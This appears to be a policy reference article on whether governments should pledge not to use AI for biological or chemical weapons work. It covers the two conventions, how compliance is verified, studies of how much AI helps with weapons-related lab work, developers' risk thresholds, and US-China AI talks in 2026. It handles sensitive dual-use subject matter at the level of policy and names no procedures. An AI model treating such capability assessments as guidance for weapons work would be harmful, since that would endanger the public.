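# State pledges not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons

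## What the treaties forbid and what AI contributes to weapons work

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals to cause harm. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, ban these weapons for nearly every country. Neither treaty mentions artificial intelligence, and both predate the AI systems that now propose new proteins, suggest drug molecules and answer questions during laboratory work. This has prompted a proposal that governments supplement the treaties by publicly declaring that their own programmes will not use AI for biological or chemical weapons work. Such a declaration is called a disavowal or a pledge.

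A president or minister can make a pledge of this kind in a speech, without negotiating with other governments or holding a vote in parliament, and a successor can drop it just as easily. For a treaty, governments negotiate a common text and each ratifies it by its own constitutional procedure, after which each is obliged to all the others to comply. But a unilateral pledge can also be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by announcing publicly, and with the intention of being bound, that it would stop.

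In a joint declaration, several governments endorse the same text, as 28 countries and the European Union did with the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. They don't ratify it, and no procedure follows if one of them breaks a commitment. A company policy covers only the firm's own products and customers. OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse to help a customer with weapons work, but neither has any say over a defence ministry that runs its own model.

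### The two bans

The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs for countries that have yet to join, reproduces Article I of the convention (BWC). Under that article, members undertake never, in any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Peaceful justification includes "prophylactic" and "protective" purposes, so a government may make vaccines and detectors, and may hold small amounts of a dangerous organism to do so. The article does not list use among the forbidden acts. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned use in war, and BWC members have since agreed that the convention bans it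 too.

Article I of the CWC commits each member never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, never to make military preparations for using them, and never to help or encourage anyone else to do any of this. Each member must also destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons factories it has, and may not use riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare.

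Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Munitions and equipment also count, even when empty, if they were designed specifically to release such chemicals. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity.

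Both treaties apply a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Whether an agent or chemical is banned depends on what its owner intends to do with it, and its type and quantity serve as evidence of that intention. For example, the CWC allows a waterworks to keep tanks of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that filled shells with the same gas would hold chemical weapons. A stock that matches what the town's water supply consumes supports the innocent explanation, while a much larger stock on a military base with no water to treat does not. Chlorine appears on none of the CWC's lists of chemicals. Those lists determine what governments must declare to inspectors, and the ban covers far more than the chemicals on them.

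The drafters chose this form so that the treaties would not go out of date, and it largely works for AI. Article I of the BWC covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban applies to a toxin first designed by a computer model just as it does to one from a soil bacterium. Because the ban depends on purpose, outsiders have to infer what a substance or design is for. They can consider both the substance and the amount when judging a tank of chlorine, but a design in a computer file has no amount to consider.

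### Who has joined, and who checks

UNODA counts 189 parties to the BWC. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed it without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, counts 193 members. Four states are outside that treaty, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

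Egypt and Israel are not parties to either treaty. Syria has joined only the chemical treaty, and North Korea only the biological one. The United States, China and Russia belong to both, so any pledge they made would come on top of bans they have already accepted.

The two conventions differ most in how compliance is checked. The CWC has an international organisation with inspectors, while the BWC has a four-person office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings and collects paperwork. Member states agreed in 2022 to increase its staff from three to four. Under the BWC, a government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Negotiators have tried and failed to agree on an inspection system for the BWC.

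What BWC members do have is a yearly return, which diplomats call a confidence-building measure. They agreed on the practice in 1986, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (2025) traces how the forms have changed since. By 15 April each year a government is supposed to report on:

- its high-containment laboratories and its biodefence research (state work to protect people, animals or crops against biological attack);
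- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- its policy on publishing research, and its laws;
- any past weapons or defence programmes;
- its vaccine factories.

The annual returns that governments file under the Biological Weapons Convention have no heading for software. In September 2025 the convention's Implementation Support Unit reported that the most returns filed in any year was 113, from about 60% of members, and that 108 had arrived in 2025 by the middle of that month. So roughly two in five member governments file nothing, and the convention gives nobody the power to visit a laboratory to check a return.

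The CWC also starts with declarations, but inspectors then check them on site. Governments declare their activities involving chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but are not made in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have legitimate uses and are made in such quantities. Governments must also declare certain other plants that might be capable of making weapons-related material. By the end of August 2025, OPCW had carried out 4,891 routine industry inspections in more than 80 countries and 3,518 inspections connected with weapons themselves. Members have destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared stockpiles, with the United States finishing last, in July 2023.

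In addition to routine visits, the treaty provides for challenge inspections, its strongest tool. Any member can demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's Executive Council can stop it. In nearly thirty years no government has asked for one, and challenge inspections have taken place only as training exercises.

Syria's case suggests that inspectors are better at verifying declared chemicals than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, and the OPCW confirmed their destruction in January 2016. But the OPCW could never verify that Syria's declaration was complete. It documented numerous chemical attacks in the country after 2013 and in some cases identified the Syrian armed forces as the perpetrator. The inspectors did establish that Syria had deceived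 them, while BWC members have no comparable body to do so. It is doubtful that either arrangement would detect work with AI, since the OPCW's laboratories analyse environmental and medical samples, which computation does not produce.

### The stages of a programme and the kinds of tool

Three kinds of AI system are relevant to weapons work. A language model is a general-purpose system that learns mainly from text. It can explain, plan and, when it runs as an agent, operate other software. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as the sequences of known proteins, and predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other biological structures. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. A generative chemistry model proposes small molecules expected to have certain properties, and drug companies use such models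 to find candidates worth making. Design tools have mostly been software for specialists, but language models that can run them on a user's behalf make them easier for non-specialists to use.

A weapons programme generally has to choose an agent, design or adapt it, produce it, test it and find a way to deliver it. Real programmes go back and forth between these stages, and AI helps more with some than with others.

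Choosing a biological or chemical agent is mostly reading and comparing, and a language model can speed up the reading. A government with its own specialists and archives would probably benefit more from the time saved than from any information its staff could not have found themselves.

Specialised AI tools help design proteins and molecules. Biologists and chemists have always had to search the enormous range of possibilities by trial, analogy and luck, and these tools narrow the search. They can also suggest candidates that no one would have thought to try. Many of the candidates may not work, so a laboratory still has to make and test them.

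Production requires equipment, raw materials and considerable tacit knowledge, which is skill people acquire through practice and by watching others. A language model can explain a procedure and help work out why it failed. It cannot do the physical work, although laboratory automation may change some of that. In testing, predictive models can reduce the number of candidates that need a trial, but they do not replace the trial. Delivery mostly involves older kinds of engineering, and a language model would help with it about as much as with any other engineering task.

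So AI probably matters most for work done on paper or on a computer, and least for work that requires people to handle materials. This is a guess based on the nature of the tools, and most of the public evidence concerns the narrower question of whether language models help beginners.

### How much the tools help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to also use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous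 requests) switched off. Everyone worked alone and without instructions. The five tasks, from handling a pipette to growing cells and producing a harmless virus, together represented the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

Only four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, the primary endpoint by which the researchers had agreed in advance to judge the experiment. The difference was not statistically significant. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

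Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with a language model than without one, which suggests that the models helped people start and make progress even when they did not finish the task.

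Participants with and without access to language models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, those with access came to think less of the models' help, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing something. In the DNA assembly task, the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials, and beginners had no way of noticing the errors.

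The null result is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the other, but so few people finished that the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attempt would require. Newer models have also appeared since the trial, which used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 arriving in the seventh week. The researchers point to newer biology-specific tools that make fewer of the sequence errors that caused their participants to fail.

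A more basic difficulty for the question of state pledges is that the trial measured novices, while states employ experts. A government weapons programme would have staff who learned to grow cells years ago, so a tool that makes beginners somewhat better at it would add little. But experts can also get more out of a model than beginners do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why the models scored high on biology tests but were of modest use in the laboratory. The trial does not show which of these effects is larger, so it gives a government very little evidence about what another government could do with AI.

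Developers' assessments come closer, because they also cover skilled users. Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could in effect replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2. The *Claude Fable 5* system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model) calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

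Anthropic has kept later releases at the same level. On 24 July it placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1, not CB-2. On 1 September it reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too, with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

These are a company's judgments of its own products, and outsiders can only partly check them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the September finding and highlighted how much it depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 in late May. Human studies probably better measure how much a model helps an expert, but they are slow, and Anthropic released several models that summer.

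Of the two thresholds, CB-2 is more relevant to states. Most governments that wanted a known weapon could find people able to make it, but people who could invent a new one are scarce even for governments. A state could also avoid Anthropic's safeguards by training its own model or running one whose developer has published the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a model independently. The June remark about Mythos 5 without safeguards therefore describes a government's situation better than any finding about the versions on sale.

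## Who has proposed such a pledge, and the US-China talks of 2024 to 2026

Company safeguards cannot constrain a government that runs its own model, so a pledge about state programmes has to come from governments. Few people have asked for one. The plainest description of such a pledge comes from James Lewis, who thinks the idea is premature. He was writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, shortly after US researchers used AI to design new viruses for the first time. Those viruses attack only bacteria, but the news prompted calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons, and Lewis asked what it would take to get one.

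### The leaders' commitment that Lewis describes

States could agree on a general political commitment "not to engage in research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons". Lewis thinks this would need the backing of the presidents of China, Russia and the United States, which he considers unlikely for now.

His wording covers less than the two conventions in some ways. It leaves out chemical weapons, and the word "advanced" might exempt a programme that used a language model to produce a long-known agent more quickly. But Article I of the BWC bans developing and producing weapons and does not mention research, so a government that promised to keep AI out of weapons research would accept a limit at a slightly earlier stage than the convention clearly requires.

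Lewis argues against trying now partly because he thinks AI has not caused the kind of shared fear that led to Cold War arms control. He traces a generation of arms agreements to the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened leaders in Washington and Moscow who remembered the Second World War. Russia's thinking on AI is unclear to him, and he thinks China is worried about the weaponisation of AI but confident that it can manage the risk without pausing development. He also sees little interest among top leaders. Arms control was on the agenda of every US-Soviet summit after 1960, but he describes China and Russia as preoccupied and the US administration as keener to talk about trade.

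He also expects difficulty in deciding who takes part. He thinks the United Nations has too many members for a first round, but talks between only the United States and China would leave out Russia, Europe and perhaps India, and each added party makes agreement harder. An agreement without China would be worth little, but China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and not its own.

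Verification is the other obstacle. Brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, and earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries. Lewis also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which was based on satellite images and soil samples. He says the plant was suspected of making biological weapons, but US officials actually suspected it of making an ingredient for nerve gas. The example still shows how difficult verification is, since the evidence against the plant looked much weaker after the attack than before it. Weapons design on a computer would be even harder to verify because it would leave no soil samples.

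Lewis is less convincing when he plays down the danger by arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but so hard to use that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. But Japan's army spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and in 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American newsrooms and senators, killing five people. Lewis is probably right, though, that an attacker risks infecting his own side, and that a better design would not solve every delivery problem.

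Lewis suggests performance thresholds as an alternative to a general commitment. His model is the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which exporting countries restrict missiles by range and payload. An AI version would set a measurable level of capability at which controls begin. But he doesn't think anyone understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. The inconclusive trial by Hong and colleagues and Anthropic's doubts about its own finding on Mythos 5 both support this view.

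Unlike a pledge, a threshold would apply to a tool whatever its owner meant to do with it, so it would cover a vaccine laboratory as well as a weapons programme. A pledge would follow the general purpose criterion and exempt the vaccine laboratory, but it would lack the main advantage of a threshold, which is that outsiders can, at least in principle, measure it.

For now, Lewis would rather amend existing non-proliferation agreements, and he doubts that the world will ever need one specifically for AI. But most of his argument concerns agreements, and a pledge doesn't have to be one. A president can announce a national policy without agreeing with Moscow about the threat or deciding whether to include India. Lewis's objections about common fear and the number of participants are therefore strong objections to a joint declaration but barely apply to a unilateral one. His objection about verification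 applies equally to both.

### Proposals from scientists and policy groups

Other groups have worked on related questions without proposing a pledge. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue on military AI. INHR, an organisation with an arm in Geneva, hosts the dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The participants include retired generals and diplomats and come from 13 countries, including China, Russia, India and the United States. A working group on AI and biotechnology first met in May 2024 and continued through 2025, including alongside BWC meetings in Geneva.

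Fourteen organisations endorsed the result, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS experts helped draft it, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing documents. These endorsements show that a text on AI and biological weapons can attract support across the main political divides, at least among institutions that do not speak for their governments.

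Although retired generals took part, most of the 20 recommendations concern civilian science and industry rather than state weapons programmes. They include safety tests for AI models, limits on releasing model weights and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Under Recommendation 17, governments would "reaffirm and strengthen the international norm against the creation of biological weapons" and consider setting up a source of scientific advice for BWC members. Under Recommendation 18, they would discuss possible international agreements on the most serious risks. A government could follow both recommendations without saying anything about its own laboratories.

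One of INHR's recommendations does apply to governments' own conduct. INHR wants states to be able to red-team AI models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out what dangerous help they can give. It asks testers to avoid confirming a risk in the laboratory when the experiment could create something dangerous. This would limit defensive research, where a pledge is hardest to interpret, and a government could adopt the limit without waiting for others.

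The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading AI scientists, used blunter language after meeting in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits that no AI system should cross. The limit on weapons rules out any system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that would breach the BWC or the CWC. The word "actors" presumably includes governments. Only states are parties to the conventions, so the reference to violating them makes most sense if it concerns states.

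Read literally, the IDAIS limit is stricter than a disavowal, because it would rule out any system that gave anybody substantial help with designing such weapons, whatever its owner promised to do with it. Developers may already have reached this limit, given Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The scientists would require developers to demonstrate that their systems stay within the limits, but would leave enforcement to national regulators, which works poorly when the developer is the state's own defence ministry. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting of the same scientists in Venice, repeats the demand that developers satisfy their domestic authorities.

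The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended the Beijing meeting. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but their enthusiasm does not commit any government to anything.

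Two years later the dialogue did ask states for a commitment. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists called on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities as a common threat, and to commit to coordinated efforts to prevent it. They warned that non-state actors with little technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. The commitment they sought was mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from others, and did not cover how states might use their own.

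Jack Goldsmith of the University of Technology Sydney (not the Harvard law professor of the same name) makes a case for this approach in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, a paper for the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute. He accepts that individual states may pursue their own biological weapons programmes, but argues that no state gains from the unchecked spread of openly available AI models that could help terrorists make such weapons. He proposes better US intelligence on biological threats, shared with allies and potentially with China, and common standards for screening work on dangerous agents in private laboratories.

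This is sensible diplomacy, because two governments that suspect each other can still cooperate against terrorists without admitting or denying anything about themselves. But it leaves out states, which have the most money, staff and secrecy. Goldsmith complains that states with active programmes face no real scrutiny under the BWC, yet neither of his recommendations would change that.

### What the United States and China have agreed about AI

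Official talks between Washington and Beijing have mostly taken the same direction, except in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to a later AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Each government included the point in its written summary of the meeting, but the two leaders signed no joint document.

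China had resisted this only months earlier. That summer, Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council said that every country should agree to keep autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that, according to the White House, China had refused to commit to this. The change suggests that leaders can agree on a single sentence about AI and weapons fairly quickly once they want to.

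The nuclear statement is the nearest precedent for a disavowal in the US-China talks, because both leaders accepted a limit on what their own forces would do with AI. That limit was relatively easy to accept, since both countries openly possess nuclear weapons and a promise to keep a human in charge of them reveals nothing awkward. But both have renounced biological and chemical weapons, so if a president announced that no state programme would use AI to make them, a suspicious listener might wonder whether the country had a secret weapons programme.

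Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Analysts had said beforehand that both leaders worried about new biological weapons designed with AI. After the talks, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the two sides would draw up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Standard reported both men's remarks. Guo's did not mention non-state actors, so at that stage only the American side had given this purpose for the dialogue.

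Before Xi's visit to Washington, American and Chinese officials had been working on an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Bessent's wish for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". In September, after the summit, each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the passages on AI side by side, and they are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

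The texts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text kept "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the US position and respected its wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Since the two governments published separate texts and did not agree on a name for the technology, jointly defining the tools that a pledge covers would probably take some work.

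According to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed during the talks on 24 September that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said that both leaders had agreed to this, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The phrase is broad enough to cover both fraud and a state's use of AI to design a weapon, and neither Xi nor Wang mentioned biological or chemical weapons in these accounts.

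The incident channel would do little to expose a weapons programme. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. People would notice these events, but a state laboratory that quietly used a design tool for weapons work would cause no incident, and its government would be unlikely to report it.

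The channel was not running by the middle of November either. VOA (2026), citing sources who had spoken to Reuters, noted that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Three people briefed on the preparations said that other talks would deal with managing potential misuse. In a speech on 10 November about what he expected from the dialogue, Bessent mentioned comparing methods for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

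The testing may be relevant to biological weapons, because developers already test their models for dangerous biological knowledge. If American and Chinese evaluators compared such tests, each side would learn something about what the other considered dangerous. However, the comparison would cover only models that companies intend to release, not military models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the American and Chinese accounts of this meeting differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts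 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi had used similar words in September about AI in general.

So the evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's account. It may well be accurate, since Chinese summaries often leave things out and China had already endorsed the principle of human control of AI for nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

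Even if China confirmed the understanding Bessent described, it would not cover weapons research. Designing a toxin is not a major military operation, and scientists who used an AI tool to do it would still be humans involved in a decision. A state could therefore use AI throughout a biological weapons programme without breaking the promise.

On the same day, Trump also told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American public broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention guardrails.

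Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, the three presidents whose support Lewis considered essential, also met as a group for the first time during the November trip. According to KJZZ, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Lewis's complaint that leaders are not interested in talking about AI no longer applies to the United States and China, which discussed it at three summits in 2026. It still applies to biological weapons, since none of the official accounts of those summits mentions a state programme for biological or chemical weapons in either country.

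### Two declarations on military AI

Governments that wanted to make a joint pledge could model it on the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a short non-binding text that the United States launched and other governments can endorse. The declaration does not mention biological or chemical weapons, but it has most of the parts that such a pledge would need.

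The endorsing states agree that military use of AI must comply with international law, and that they should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure this. They promise to apply the declaration's measures to their own forces, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. They define AI broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. A definition like that would cover both language models and biological design tools, and drafters would not have to revise it for each new product.

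The declaration is weak because words like "appropriate" let each government decide what to review and what to release, and other governments have no way under the declaration to challenge those decisions. The drafting history is also discouraging for anyone who wants specific promises about weapons of mass destruction. The first version, from February 2023, included a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version governments endorsed that November does not.

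In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of 20 principles, down from around 60 that had endorsed a more modest text at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. The United States had endorsed the Seoul text, but neither it nor China signed the 2026 declaration, as Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and agreed to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security".

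Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This may suggest a trade-off between what a declaration contains and who will sign it, though several people at the summit also blamed tension between the United States and Europe, which had made governments wary of joint agreements generally.

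The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. The dilemma should be milder for biological and chemical weapons, because nearly every government has already renounced them and would give up no lawful activity by promising not to design them with AI. A government that still hesitated would more likely be concerned about how much of its biodefence work it might have to explain.

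None of these declarations and summit accounts contains a statement by a government that its own programmes will not use AI for biological or chemical weapons work. A government may have made such a disavowal elsewhere, for example in a national AI strategy or in a speech at a BWC or OPCW meeting or in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. But that disavowal would be unilateral, and it has not become part of what the United States and China publicly say they have agreed.

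## What a pledge would add to the two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban these weapons regardless of the tools a state uses to make them. A member state that pledges not to make them with AI is therefore promising to follow law that already binds it.

### The redundancy objection

In 2006, BWC members agreed that Article I applies to "all scientific and technological developments" in the life sciences and other relevant fields (reprinted in the BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole*, 2011). They reaffirmed this in 2016, according to UNODA's *Science and technology*. This wording covers AI without an amendment, because computer science becomes a relevant field when someone uses it to design a toxin. Article XII also requires members to consider new science at each review conference, which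 they hold about every five years (reproduced in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*).

The CWC's definitions also cover new chemicals. The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on the body can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, which includes a molecule with these effects newly proposed by a computer model.

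The second and more damaging half of the objection is that a pledge might make the law less clear for everyone without restraining anyone. Lawyers tend to presume that a formal statement has some effect. If an American president announced that no US laboratory would use AI to make biological weapons, people would ask what the announcement had changed, and one possible answer is that AI had been allowed until then. A government looking for a loophole could argue that the ban covers AI only in countries that have pledged. And a government prepared to break two treaties in secret would hardly be deterred by a pledge.

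The first half of this is right, at least for a pledge that only repeats the treaties, but the second half looks weaker against the record. BWC members have been naming particular technologies since 1986, when they listed microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology as sources of concern. A later BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* also lists molecular biology and applications of genome studies. Each time, the members put "inter alia" before the list and reaffirmed that Article I applies to all such developments, so it would be hard to argue from those texts that a field missing from the list was exempt.

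Those, however, were joint statements by the treaty's members about what it means, and such statements carry weight in interpreting it. A president speaking alone can't narrow the convention for anyone else, so the legal danger is small, but he also can't settle what it means.

The standard way to deal with AI would therefore be for BWC members to name it jointly, but that is slow. In 2022 they decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and advising members, and asked a working group to recommend how. In October 2025 the group still had only a draft, the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025).

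Scientists have at least held a trial run of the mechanism, using AI as the topic. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, brought 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste in February 2024. *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), the report of the meeting, notes that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. The participants deliberately made no recommendations. A head of government who wants to make a statement about AI sooner than this process allows has to do so alone.

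### Three sample pledges

How much a pledge adds depends on its wording. The three texts below are this reference's own illustrations, and each goes further than the one before. No government has proposed any of them.

- Pledge A: "Our state will not use artificial intelligence to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use the biological and chemical weapons that the two conventions ban."
- Pledge B: "No ministry, armed force, police force, laboratory or contractor of our state will use artificial intelligence in the research, design, development, testing or production of biological or chemical weapons, including chemicals for incapacitating people in law enforcement, other than riot-control agents. The minister of defence will answer to parliament for compliance."
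- Pledge C: "Our state makes pledge B. It will also publish each year a list of the defensive projects in which it uses artificial intelligence to design biological agents, toxins or toxic chemicals, and it will not use artificial intelligence to design one more dangerous than those already known, even for defence."

| Point | The conventions | Pledge A | Pledge B | Pledge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
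| Developing and making weapons | Banned with any tool | Repeats the ban for AI | Repeats the ban for AI | Repeats the ban for AI |
| Research and computer-only design | Not named in the BWC; probably covered by the CWC | Adds nothing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Incapacitating chemicals for police use | Partly disputed | Adds nothing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| States outside a convention | No treaty obligation | A new promise, for AI only | A new promise, for AI only | A new promise, for AI only |
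| Laboratories and contractors | Each state must pass its own measures | Not mentioned | Named | Named |
| Responsible official | A contact point or national authority | None | A minister who answers to parliament | A minister who answers to parliament |
| Defensive design work | Allowed if purpose, type and quantity fit | Allowed | Allowed, with no new disclosure | Listed yearly and limited |

Pledge A would add no legal obligations for a state that belongs to both conventions. It might still have some use, since diplomats often reaffirm old promises and officials may pay more attention to a promise that their current president has made in person. But other governments would learn very little from it, because a state with a secret programme could make the pledge without giving anything up, and an honest state could reasonably refuse it as redundant.

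Pledge C depends mostly on what a government does in the name of biodefence, where the same design can be used for a vaccine or a weapon. Pledge B already includes the other possible additions.

### Research and development

Article I of the BWC does not mention research, and this has troubled people since long before AI. The negotiators had a practical reason to leave it out, because an experiment with a dangerous organism can look the same whether the scientist wants a vaccine or a weapon.

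AI makes the omission matter more, because so much can now be done before any laboratory work begins. If a state laboratory used an AI tool to design a new toxin, saved the file and stopped there, it would be unclear whether the state had developed a toxin.

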